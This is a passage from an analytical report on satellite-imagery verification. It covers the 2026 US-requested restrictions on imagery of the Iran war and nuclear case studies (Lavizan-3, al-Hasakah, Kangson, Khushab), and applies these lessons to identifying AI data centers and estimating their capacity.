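The third step was much more severe. On April 4, Planet announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, going back to March 9. This time it named the government, telling customers that Washington had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold." Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended, according to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Until then it would release images case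 by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest, which left the company to judge whose research was in the public interest.

Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that all providers got the request. The government may not have needed to ask Vantor, because the company already restricted sales. Vantor has for years reserved the right to limit who can order new images, or buy existing ones, of places where American and allied forces are operating, and it was already applying such limits in March.

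Planet reopened its archive in early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). About 250,000 high-resolution images became available. Israel National News reported that BBC News used them to study damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, with particular attention to nuclear-related areas at Isfahan and Bushehr.

American attacks on Iran resumed on July 7, and on July 13 the European Union agreed to an American request from May to delay the release of free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of one area by 24 hours. The coordinates in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) mark a stretch of open water in and beyond the Gulf of Oman, so the delay could hide ships but no Iranian nuclear site. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the area as the Gulf. On July 29,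 the Council declared the decision's publication null and void in a one-sentence notice, the *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), which gives no reason and leaves it unclear whether the delay itself ended.

Evidence about the autumn is less complete. On October 6, Apollo Mapping told clients in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it couldn't deliver high-resolution images had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased. Five weeks later, the *New York Times* published an opinion video in which researcher Ollie Ballinger accused the US government of pressing companies to hide the effects of its strikes. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, presented the video as evidence of new pressure and of limits that had spread across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. But Ballinger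 was describing much of the year, so the video doesn't establish that the limits grew again after October.

As of early December 2026, Planet is restricting images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at the US government's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). Vantor also restricts images, but attributes this to its own policy. The exact boundaries of the restrictions are unclear. They can't be a complete blackout, because someone was still supplying images recent enough for the Institute to describe the tunnels at Behjatabad as they stood on November 24.

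### Requests, orders and purchases

The government can legally order such limits, a power known as shutter control. Every American company that operates imaging satellites needs a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the license lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security. As of May 2026, the government had never formally used this power. When it revised the rules in 2020, it also promised that any restriction would cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary."

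A request needs no formal order and, in practice, faces no such test. Companies could in principle refuse one, but Ballinger and Toombs (2026) point out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* that the government is their biggest customer. Defense and intelligence is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50% last year. Compliance with these requests therefore seems less than fully voluntary.

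Congress may make the arrangement more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

Washington has restricted images in other ways before. For many years a US law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, kept American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than 2 m. Regulators relaxed the limit to 40 cm after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper ones, according to KeepTrack. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, a Pentagon mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country. Ikonos still had no commercial rival there, so one contract was enough. Buying out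 today's market would mean paying dozens of operators in many countries, and some would refuse.

### Did the restrictions make anyone safer?

Planet said it worried that an adversary might use its images to attack allied troops and civilians. This fear is reasonable, because a fresh image can show where aircraft are parked or whether a missile hit its target, and an attacker can use that information to plan the next strike.

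But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American seller, and Iran had other sources. It acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide the images that American companies were withholding.

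Sam Lair, then at the James Martin Center, thought it right to keep adversaries from using commercial images for targeting. But Lair told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that the indefinite hold added anything. Lair guessed that the hold had more to do with embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, a former Vantor project manager who co-founded a nonprofit satellite project, also suspected that the aim was to restrict what the public could see of the war.

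The motive is hard to prove, since the government agencies that CJR contacted either declined to comment or did not reply. Lair's distinction between a delay and a hold is persuasive, though. Aircraft and troops have often moved after two weeks, so an old image doesn't reliably show where they are, but it still clearly shows a destroyed building. An indefinite hold therefore prevents much more checking than a delay does, while adding relatively little protection. The best counterargument is that bases and radars don't move, so even an old image might help someone plan an attack on them.

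How much a delay hurts depends on the work. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the hold blocked access to images during the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that even a two-week delay made his team less certain while events were still unfolding. Someone following tunnel construction at Pickaxe Mountain could tolerate a two-week delay fairly easily. A four-month delay would be harder to tolerate, particularly just after air strikes, when Iran might be moving equipment or sealing entrances. In early March, Vantor had published a post claiming that its images showed rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites. Within days, its occasional public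 releases of Gulf images stopped too.

### What analysts used instead

Some customers switched to European, Asian and South American images bought through resellers, and others switched to Airbus. Energy traders, insurers and shipping companies also switched sellers, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. Bellingcat used free radar data from Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

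The *Washington Post* found a more surprising substitute in satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published of what they described as successful strikes on American bases. Because Iran had reason to fake the images, the reporters identified the location in each one and compared them with older Planet images and free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They checked 109 of 128 images against Sentinel-2, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). The *Post* counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

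This works because a coarse image from a trusted source can partly check a sharp one from an untrustworthy source. At 10 m resolution, Sentinel-2 can't show what happened to a small radar, but it can show that a large building is gone or that the ground around it has burned. If the sharp image agrees with everything the coarse one can show, its finer details become more believable, though not certain. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence that the Iranian ones were legitimate.

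### Could the same happen to data centers?

No government or image seller is known to restrict images of data centers specifically. The 2026 limits apply to whole areas, including any data centers in them. Planet's 14-day delay on images of the Gulf states, for example, covered Khazna's data center in Ajman. Apollo Mapping also mentions no-go zones in "some places in Europe and North America," without naming them. A data center could fall inside such a zone just because it is near a military base.

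A deliberate restriction would be more serious, and the nuclear record is less reassuring here than it looks, because Iran, North Korea and Syria could not stop American companies from selling images of them. The United States has most of the data centers on Epoch AI's list and licenses Planet and Vantor. If it joined an agreement to limit AI development and wanted to hide a violation, it could ask those companies to withhold images. It might have a legitimate reason to ask, for instance that a particular data center ran military systems. The closest precedent is the old US limit on images of Israel, which protected a US ally.

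A short delay in releasing images would do little harm, because a large data center takes many months to build. A long delay would do more, though releasing the images later might undo some of the harm. BBC News was able to fill in the missing months in Iran because satellites had kept photographing the country while sales were suspended. If a company refused to photograph a site at all, there might be no image to release later.

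Airbus is the obvious alternative source of sharp images, and Epoch AI already uses it. A group worried about American pressure could buy directly from Europe instead of through an American reseller. But Airbus would not discuss its policy on images of the Gulf with CJR, and the EU's July decision showed that an American request can also succeed in Brussels. Kelevitch calls this sort of switch a change of "creditors" in writing about Gulf governments that want their own satellites. A monitor would be safer with suppliers in several countries whose governments are unlikely to agree on what to hide.

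Free images could replace only part of what commercial images provide. With Sentinel-2 alone, analysts could tell that a large site was growing, but they could not count its cooling fans. They could also use Sentinel-2 images to check sharper pictures from the site's owner, much as the *Post* did with Iran's pictures.

Monitors can also hire a plane to photograph sites in the United States, as environmental campaigners did over xAI's site in Memphis. A photographer in a plane can get more detail than a commercial satellite and can see the sides of a building as well as its roof. The US government can close airspace, but it would have to do so openly, and people could still take photographs from nearby roads. Foreign monitors cannot fly over sites in China, so they would depend on satellites there, although the US government would have much less reason to keep those images off the market.

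## Working out what a building is for

Even a sharp satellite image shows only roofs, walls and whatever stands outdoors. To work out what happens inside, analysts mostly study confirmed examples of a type of facility and look for the same features, called its signature, at the suspect building.

A feature is a useful signature of an enrichment plant if most enrichment plants have it and few other buildings do. A perimeter wall is a poor signature in North Korea because all sorts of factories there have one. Enrichment plants have few good signatures because they can look much like ordinary factories.

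### Why rarity matters

Even a good signature misleads when the thing it identifies is rare. Suppose a feature appears at 90% of enrichment plants and only 2% of other buildings. The table shows what an analyst would find after checking 10,000 buildings for this feature. All numbers are illustrative.

| Illustrative numbers for 10,000 buildings | If 1 in 1,000 is an enrichment plant | If 1 in 20 is an enrichment plant |
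|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | 10 | 500 |
| Enrichment plants with the feature (90%) | 9 | 450 |
| Other buildings with the feature (2%) | about 200 | 190 |
| Chance that a match is an enrichment plant | about 4% | about 70% |

The signature is equally accurate in both columns. But when plants are rare, the 2% error rate applies to nearly 10,000 ordinary buildings and produces about 200 false matches, compared with 9 real ones.

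In practice, the difference between the columns is usually whether the analyst has a lead. An analyst scanning every large building in a country is in the situation described by the first column, or a worse one. An analyst who has heard from a credible source that a certain town has a plant, and who can see 20 candidate buildings there, is in the second. A good lead therefore makes the identification more reliable, as well as saving search time.

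A second feature helps a lot if it is just as selective as the first and independent of it. Even if only 1 in 1,000 buildings were an enrichment plant, about two in three buildings with both features would be enrichment plants. Features that tend to occur together add much less, so an analyst who already knows that a building has a wall learns little from also seeing a guard post.

A missing feature is evidence too. If a building starts with a 1 in 20 chance of being an enrichment plant, that chance falls to only about 0.5% when the feature is missing. This result depends on 90% of enrichment plants having the feature, but nobody can measure the real share well because the world has few enrichment plants and some of them are secret.

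### Lavizan-3: a passport printer in Tehran

On February 24, 2015, five weeks before a deadline in the nuclear talks between Iran and six world powers, the National Council of Resistance of Iran said it had uncovered a secret enrichment site called Lavizan-3. According to the group, Iran had built underground laboratories on a military base in the northeastern suburbs of Tehran between 2004 and 2008, and had used advanced centrifuges there ever since. Space Daily (2015) reported that day that the group's spokesman called it "absolutely senseless" to continue the talks. *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*, a later account by Lewis, dates the announcement to 2014 and places the site in the northwest, but the same-day report is more reliable on both points.

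The company on the site, Matiran, makes passports and identity cards. The group said the enrichment plant was underneath.

To build a large underground hall on flat land, builders normally dig a pit, construct the hall inside it and cover it with earth. Iran did this at Natanz. At Fordow it tunneled into a mountain, but the Matiran site is flat. So if the claim was true, there should have been a large pit at the site at some point between 2004 and 2008.

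None of the 30 free Google Earth images of the site, including seven from those years, shows any excavation. Lewis also looked for ventilation structures and an electrical substation, both visible at Fordow, and found neither. An owner can camouflage a vent, but hiding its construction is much harder.

Baxter (2015) also pointed out in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* that the snow over the supposed plant had no bare patches, although warm air from an underground hall should have melted it. The site had no tunnel entrance for trucks. Baxter, then a doctoral student, saw no motor vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years.

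The missing pit is the best evidence of these, because even a modest underground laboratory requires digging. Seven images in four or five years leave gaps of many months, but Baxter found that the ground at the alleged location had been untouched since 2004. The missing trucks prove very little, because a dozen images capture only a dozen moments in a decade. The missing substation matters only if the plant was large. The group had spoken of research as well as enrichment, and a few test centrifuges wouldn't need much power.

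The group had also released a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to keep radiation in. An enrichment plant doesn't need such a door, since a couple of sheets of paper will stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. Outside analysts soon found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that makes doors for bank vaults. The group then released another copy to show that it hadn't downloaded the picture. But the full picture includes windows, which an underground hall would not have, and it matches a series of photographs from the door company's factory.

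Lewis concedes that the satellite images raised serious doubts about the claim without disproving it. Better evidence came from OpenStreetMap, a free map whose volunteers upload GPS records of their journeys. One volunteer, whom Lewis calls SK, had uploaded four traces of trips to and from the Matiran site on consecutive days in 2014. The time stamps on each trace show that SK sat in Tehran traffic but drove at speed past the spot where the group claimed there were roadblocks.

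Lewis and Paul-Anton Krüger, a German journalist, tracked SK down. SK worked for a company that makes serialization machines, confirmed that Matiran produced identity documents, and said that foreign contractors visited the site regularly. Iran would have been reckless to hide an enrichment plant under a building that foreigners visited so often, even if they might not have seen a basement. The satellite images also largely rule out a basement, because they show no excavation for one.

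Lewis published the findings in *Foreign Policy*. The US government said it did not believe the group, and the story faded almost immediately. In 1998, by contrast, a similar false alarm about a North Korean tunnel at Kumchang-ri took up months of American diplomats' time. The evidence rules out the plant the group described, but, as Baxter pointed out, Iran could still have been hiding advanced centrifuges somewhere else.

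### Al-Hasakah: a spinning mill in Syria

By 2015 the National Council of Resistance had a mixed record and openly wanted the nuclear talks to end, so its claims were easy to doubt. The suspicions about al-Hasakah, a city in northeastern Syria, were harder to dismiss because they came from people close to the IAEA.

On November 1, 2011, the Associated Press reported that a complex in Syria closely matched the design of an enrichment plant meant for Libya. The design came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. According to the story, which The Washington Times (2011) carried, the IAEA also had letters in which a Syrian official proposed scientific cooperation with Khan. Israel had destroyed Syria's secret reactor four years earlier. The complex now appeared to be a cotton mill, and investigators had found no trace of nuclear work there,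 but the resemblance seemed unlikely to be a coincidence.

Lewis's later summary mistakenly dates the news story to 2009. The Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011) reports that IAEA experts began to notice the resemblance that year, which may explain the mistake.

The coincidence was less unlikely than it looked. Syria has many large industrial buildings, and anyone who compares enough of them with a floor plan will eventually find a good match. People had good reason to look after the reactor was revealed. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), Lewis wondered what had drawn attention to this building in particular, and remarked that people were likely to scrutinize almost any big building in Syria at the time.

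According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2011), that post appeared on October 24, eight days before the news story. Reporters had been calling people about the site, and Lewis matched the satellite image to photographs taken on the ground. The factory had a website with many pictures of textile machines.

The pictures did not settle the matter, because Syria could have built the halls for centrifuges and put textile-spinning machines in them later. The Washington Institute, a think tank, proposed that inspectors check the thickness of the concrete floor. Analysts also needed to know when the halls were built. The oldest image in Google Earth was from 2004, but Lewis could just make out the main building in a very blurry image from 2001.

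A reader of Lewis's blog commented that the mill once had East German machines and that the Germans should be able to verify this. The website's pictures showed the logos of several textile machinery makers, so Krüger started calling them. One company's representative remembered installing equipment there in 2003 and watching the Syrians throw out the old machines, some of them from Textima, a state-owned East German firm. Krüger then called one of Textima's successors and reached its chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, who said of the mill, "I built that thing!"

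Grobe had been chief engineer on the project from the spring of 1981 until the handover in April 1984. He described the layout correctly before seeing the satellite image, and could explain its oddities. There were three storage halls of different sizes, for example, because one held finished goods, one held raw cotton and the smallest held polyester, which made up a third of the blend.

Memory can be wrong about dates, so Lewis looked for an image from the time. A Landsat picture from May 1984 shows the factory as a faint blue box, which lines up with the modern building when the two images are matched by their river and roads. Khan's first documented approach to any foreign customer was in January 1984, nearly three years after Grobe started work, so the mill can't have been a copy of Khan's design. In Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), Lewis considered that Khan's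 network might instead have designed the Libyan plant to look like a textile factory.

Lewis's later summary dates the construction to both the early 1990s and the early 1980s. The Landsat picture also shows that only the early 1980s can be right.

The professionals who made this error had access to documents that outsiders had never seen. As Lewis noted, the IAEA could also have telephoned the manufacturers, but a reporter can do that without causing a diplomatic incident. The correction also came from old, very coarse images, which were more useful at al-Hasakah than sharp new ones because of when they were taken.

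### Kangson: the suspicion that held up

In May 2018 the *Washington Post*, citing work by Albright, reported that North Korea had a second, secret enrichment site. On June 30 it published US intelligence's name for the site, Kangson. Kangson is an old name for Chollima, a steel town near Pyongyang, so Lewis's team ruled out the large facilities around Chollima that had a known purpose. That left a walled complex a kilometer off the main road to the port of Nampo. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) published the location in July.

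The main hall measured about 110 by 50 meters. Apartment blocks of up to seven stories stood next to it, in an area of mostly simple houses. The site also had two monuments of the kind North Korea often puts up after its leader visits, although state media had never shown such a visit. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the hall's roof was clear while neighboring roofs were covered in snow, so something inside was giving off heat.

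An arms factory could have all of these features. Lewis told The Diplomat that "we can’t say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant." An unnamed US government source confirmed that the complex was the site American intelligence called Kangson. That confirmation was stronger evidence than any of the visible features, though readers had no way to check it. Even American intelligence had difficulty recognizing the building. It noted construction there in 2007 but didn't suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

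Others doubted that it was an enrichment plant. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location, among other things, suggested another use. The most detailed challenge was 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), which set out the case of Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA.

Heinonen focused on what was missing. Centrifuges need carefully controlled temperatures, but Kangson appeared to have no air conditioning units, which are visible at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's Kahuta plant. There were no obvious workshops for maintaining centrifuges, and no installation for moving uranium gas between cylinders. A plant of that size would make 40 to 60 cylinder transfers a year, but governments watching the site, presumably with better satellites than those available commercially, had told a United Nations panel that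 they had not noticed any.

Heinonen also thought the building's design was poorly suited to housing centrifuges. Images taken during construction in 2002 and 2003 show a window pattern that suggests a second story with a concrete floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that weigh several hundred kilograms each, which Heinonen considered too heavy for an upper floor. Putting the machines beneath a heavy floor would be risky in an earthquake. He concluded that Kangson was probably a workshop for centrifuge parts, but that only an inspection on the ground could establish its function.

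Heinonen's argument was serious, and better structured than the case he was disputing, because he started from what an enrichment plant must have rather than from what looked suspicious. Its weakness was that he based his list of requirements on only a few known plants, and North Korea was free to build the next one differently.

The IAEA was cautious about Kangson for years. In its August 2024 report, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, it said only that the site "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon enrichment plant, and that it could not confirm what went on there without access. It had also seen an annex being added to the main building between February and April of that year.

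Less than three weeks later, on September 13, North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting a hall full of centrifuges, but didn't name the place. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the news service NK Pro compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that the hall was probably at Kangson, according to the center's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reported that some experts initially still thought Kim had gone to Yongbyon or to a third site.

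The IAEA eventually concluded that Kangson was an enrichment site. In March 2025 its head, Rafael Grossi, described the pictures as showing "an undeclared enrichment facility at the Kangson Complex," The Korea Herald reported. That September, Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, used Kangson as a reference for assessing another site, saying that a new building at Yongbyon had similar dimensions and features.

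The new building at Yongbyon turned out to be an enrichment plant, as Grossi had feared. On June 3, 2026, Kim visited another new enrichment plant, and VERTIC, a London group that specializes in verification, identified it as that building, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The IAEA reached the same conclusion by comparing the official photographs with satellite images taken during the building's construction.

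The photographs also weaken one of Heinonen's objections. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports that they indicate North Korea has installed centrifuges on both floors of the new plant. The new plant is more than 20 years younger than the main hall at Kangson, so this doesn't prove that Kangson has the same arrangement. But an upper floor is now weak evidence against enrichment.

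The IAEA now treats Kangson as a working enrichment site and sees signs that the 2024 annex began operating in January 2026. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) notes that the agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. The identification is very probably right, but it rests on North Korea's own photographs and how well they match the building. The photographs can't show when enrichment started. The Diplomat's suggestion that the plant may have been running by 2003 remains unproven, and Heinonen could have been partly right about what the building did in earlier years.

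### Telling a data center from a warehouse

In all three nuclear cases, much of the best evidence came from someone who had been inside: a contractor, an engineer and Kim's photographer. This kind of evidence is usually much easier to get for data centers, because owners show them off and thousands of people help build them. Still, an analyst often has to start from a satellite image alone, particularly outside the United States.

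From above, the main hall of a data center and a warehouse both look like very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for a combination of three features.

The first is external cooling. AI chips produce so much heat that the equipment for removing it usually sits outside the building, on the roof or along the walls. In a sharp image it appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes.

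Data centers also have backup generators, usually diesel. These are plain boxes in a neat row beside the hall, sometimes with exhaust stacks. Unlike the cooling units, they have no visible fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The third feature is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States, it is typically an open gray slab with metal frames, boxes and cables on it. In China and the Gulf, it may be indoors, so an analyst trained on American sites could easily miss it.

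A warehouse has trucks and loading bays. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a big building is probably not a data center if those are all an analyst can see around its edges.

Each of the three features often appears without the other two. Cold stores have cooling units on the roof, and hospitals keep backup generators. A substation beside a data hall may serve an unrelated factory nearby. Bitcoin mines are more like data centers, since they too are full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling, but they often lack backup generators because an interruption costs them only some income. A factory that makes computer chips may well have all three features, although its chemical tanks and gas supplies should distinguish it from a data center.

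The combination is therefore a good signature, but the three features aren't independent evidence, because all of them result from the building's heavy use of electricity. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how often other large buildings have all three.

Here too, when AI data centers are rare, even a signature that other buildings almost never share can produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI data centers have all three features and 0.1% of other large buildings do. In a region with 100,000 large buildings, 100 of them AI data centers, a search for those features would find 90 AI data centers and about 100 other buildings.

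This is one reason the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers from scratch. Epoch AI's search in Madison County was far easier because the researchers already knew that Amazon was building there, so they only had to match a building to a known Amazon design.

False matches are also less of a problem for data centers than for enrichment plants. In much of the United States, an analyst with 190 candidates could look most of them up in permit databases and discard the wrong ones, which would not be possible with 190 suspect buildings in North Korea.

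The opposite mistake, overlooking a real data center, is harder to fix. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. An analyst who treated visible fans as essential would rule it out. A feature can be missing because the owner has solved the same problem in another way, which Heinonen seems to have overlooked when considering the air conditioning at Kangson.

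Amazon's fanless buildings are still recognizable from their long rows of backup generators and their familiar design. Epoch AI expects fanless buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power. For now, though, an AI data center can lack fans, the most distinctive feature of such buildings, even when its owner isn't trying to hide it.

An owner who did want to hide could go further by moving into an existing building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed its Colossus computer in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the main hall might not be identifiable on its own. It can be identified by the three substations, row of gas turbines and two kinds of cooling equipment around it. A much smaller data center in an office block or an industrial park might have nothing unusual around it.

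Cooling equipment is also easier to spot than to identify exactly, as Epoch AI found when it misidentified the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

### What kind of computing, and for whom

Even if an analyst correctly identifies a building as a data center, it may have little to do with AI. Data centers that store photographs, process payments or host websites also need power, cooling and backup generators. To show what chillers look like, the Federation of American Scientists uses buildings in Chicago and Slough, west of London, whose operators rent space to many kinds of customers.

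AI chips give off more heat per square meter than most other computing equipment, so a hall with a lot of cooling for its size is more likely to contain them. A new building is also more likely to contain them than an old one. Neither sign is conclusive, and a large enough cloud computing site can look much the same.

An image taken before the roof went on may help a little. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use the exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold. That would give some indication of how much equipment the hall will contain, but not whether it is for AI, because AI servers and ordinary ones can occupy the same floor space.

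Epoch AI sometimes learns which chips a data center uses from a company announcement. Otherwise, its researchers infer the likely type from the owner, the opening date and their estimates of who has bought which chips. For example, they assume that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 uses two recent generations of Google's own AI chips. This inference is sensible when a company's purchases are fairly well known, but it would be of little use for an owner who was buying chips in secret.

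Nuclear analysts have much the same problem with enrichment. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium to 4% for a power station or 90% for a weapon, and the roof looks the same either way. IAEA inspectors can determine the enrichment level by taking a sample, but AI has no equivalent inspectors.

The identity of the user is even harder to establish. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from firms like Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. Even when Epoch has correctly estimated a site's power and chips, it may not know who is using the site or how much of it they use. Tenants can share a building or spread their work over many. Satellite images would not show a lease passing from an AI company to a bank.

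## Estimating capacity from an image

An analyst who knows that a building is a plutonium reactor or a data center still can't see how much it can produce, because the roof hides the fuel or chips. Analysts usually measure something visible whose size depends on the output, then use that measurement to estimate the output.

Cooling equipment is usually the best thing to measure at both reactors and data centers. A reactor that makes only plutonium generates no electricity, so its owner has to get rid of all the heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center also turns into heat. Neither can run for long at a higher power than its cooling equipment can handle.

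In 2006 the Institute estimated the power of a Pakistani reactor whose cooling system had not yet been built. It had to base the estimate on something other than the cooling system, and the estimate was probably at least ten times too high.

### A 5 m ring at Khushab

Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons at Khushab, in Punjab province. The first reactor there started up in 1998 and has a power of about 50 MWt, enough to make plutonium for a few weapons a year. On July 24, 2006, *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor* (Albright and Brannan 2006) revealed another reactor under construction nearby. A satellite image from June 2005, taken before the building had a roof, showed a round metal object inside, about 5 m across. Albright and Brannan took it to be the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water.

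They estimated from the diameter that the reactor could run at more than 1,000 MWt, at least 20 times the power of the first. A reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at 1,000 MWt for 220 days a year, it would make over 200 kg annually. With 4 to 5 kg in each weapon, Pakistan could make 40 to 50 weapons a year from this reactor alone.

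Estimating the reactor's power from the diameter of its vessel is much harder. Jeffrey Lewis spent a few days trying to repeat the calculation and concluded, in Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006), that the images didn't contain enough data. For a given type of reactor, power is roughly proportional to the volume of the core, so a reactor three times as large in every direction would be 27 times as powerful. But an image taken from above shows only the diameter, so the analyst has to assume the height. Lewis admired the discovery but suspected that the Institute had some help with the power estimate.

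Albright and Brannan cautioned that the estimate "remains uncertain, absent any confirmatory information from Pakistan." But this caveat came near the end of a report whose title called the reactor "much larger," and the *Washington Post* put the figure of 40 to 50 bombs a year in a front-page headline.

US officials rejected the estimate within two weeks. A State Department spokesman said the reactor would be "over 10 times less capable," and other officials told the *New York Times* that it was about the same size as the first one. They published no calculation, and they had a reason to play the reactor down, since the administration was asking Congress to support a nuclear deal with India, Pakistan's rival. But nobody could fully repeat the calculation behind the original estimate either.

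The Institute stood by its estimate in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* on August 4 (Albright and Brannan, 2006). Critics had pointed out that the two reactor buildings covered similar areas. Albright and Brannan replied that the size of the building is a poor guide to a reactor's power and that the size of the vessel is a better one. They mainly compared the new reactor with those at Savannah River, in South Carolina, which made plutonium for American weapons and had vessels of about the same diameter. The Savannah River reactors started at around 300 MWt in the mid-1950s, and their operators raised them to more than 2,000 MWt within a decade. Heavy water is expensive, so Albright and Brannan expected Pakistan to get as much power as it could from a vessel that size. They conceded that Pakistan might run the reactor at a lower power, but thought it could always increase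 the power later.

The Savannah River comparison also shows that a reactor vessel's diameter is a poor guide to its power. Vessels of about the same width ran at powers from 300 to over 2,000 MWt, so even if the ring at Khushab was the vessel, the reactor's power was uncertain by a factor of about seven.

A comparison with India's plutonium reactors would have given a much lower estimate. The vessel of the 40 MWt CIRUS reactor was 2.76 m across, and that of the 100 MWt Dhruva reactor is 3.72 m. Enlarging either vessel to 5 m across, with the same proportions and power per unit of volume, would give about 240 MWt. This rough calculation suggests that the Institute could have been right about the ring and still overestimated the capacity by a factor of about four.

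### Vessel or shield

Thomas Cochran, who directed the nuclear program of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the Institute had misidentified the ring. In *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, Cochran (2006) agreed that the vessel was a better guide than the building, but argued that the ring was a radiation shield and that a smaller vessel would later go inside it.

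CIRUS was the best evidence for this. A thick layer of graphite surrounds its 2.76 m vessel, and two rings of cast iron surround the graphite to stop radiation. The iron rings have inner and outer diameters of about 4.7 m and 5.4 m, so from above they would look very similar to the object at Khushab. Dhruva's vessel sits in a vault about 6 m across.

The two sides also disagreed about how people build reactors. Albright and Brannan, who had heard Cochran's idea by August, said builders normally install the vessel first and put the shielding around it. They could see only one round metal object. Earlier images had shown metal rings piled outside the building. Workers then lifted the rings in by crane and welded them together.

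Cochran replied that the vessels of all the heavy-water reactors in the comparison came from factories or workshops and arrived ready to install. Even the vessel of a 2,084 MWt Canadian-designed power reactor traveled to its site in China in one piece. At CIRUS, workers first had to install the heavy floor plate that supports the vessel and shielding. If Cochran was right, rings that workers welded together on site were more likely to be part of a shield than of a vessel.

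Cochran also argued that the ring looked too thick and dark to be a vessel wall, which would be thin aluminum or stainless steel. This argument was weaker because the thickness was hard to judge. The image had a resolution of 0.7 m, so the whole ring was only about seven pixels across, and even a 30 cm wall of cast iron would have been less than half a pixel wide.

Cochran estimated the reactor's power at 40 to 100 MWt. The lower figure is roughly the power of Pakistan's first reactor, and the upper figure is the power of Dhruva, whose building has a similar shape and size. Both sides agreed that the new reactor would at least double Pakistan's plutonium production, so the discovery was important even if Cochran was right.

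The images did not establish what the ring was, so Cochran looked for evidence in the cooling towers. The first reactor had a row of them about 58 m long and 10 m wide, divided into eight cells. According to a Russian estimate from the late 1950s, such towers could remove at most 0.093 to 0.116 MWt of heat per square meter.

58 m × 10 m = 580 square meters

580 × 0.093 ≈ 54 MWt

580 × 0.116 ≈ 67 MWt

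This estimate is slightly above the 40 to 50 MWt that most analysts assumed for the first reactor. That is about right for an upper limit, especially since the Russian figures may be too high for Khushab's hot summers.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000) had already estimated from the size of the same towers that they could remove 50 to 100 megawatts of heat. The Institute couldn't do this for the second reactor in 2006 because Pakistan had not yet built its cooling system.

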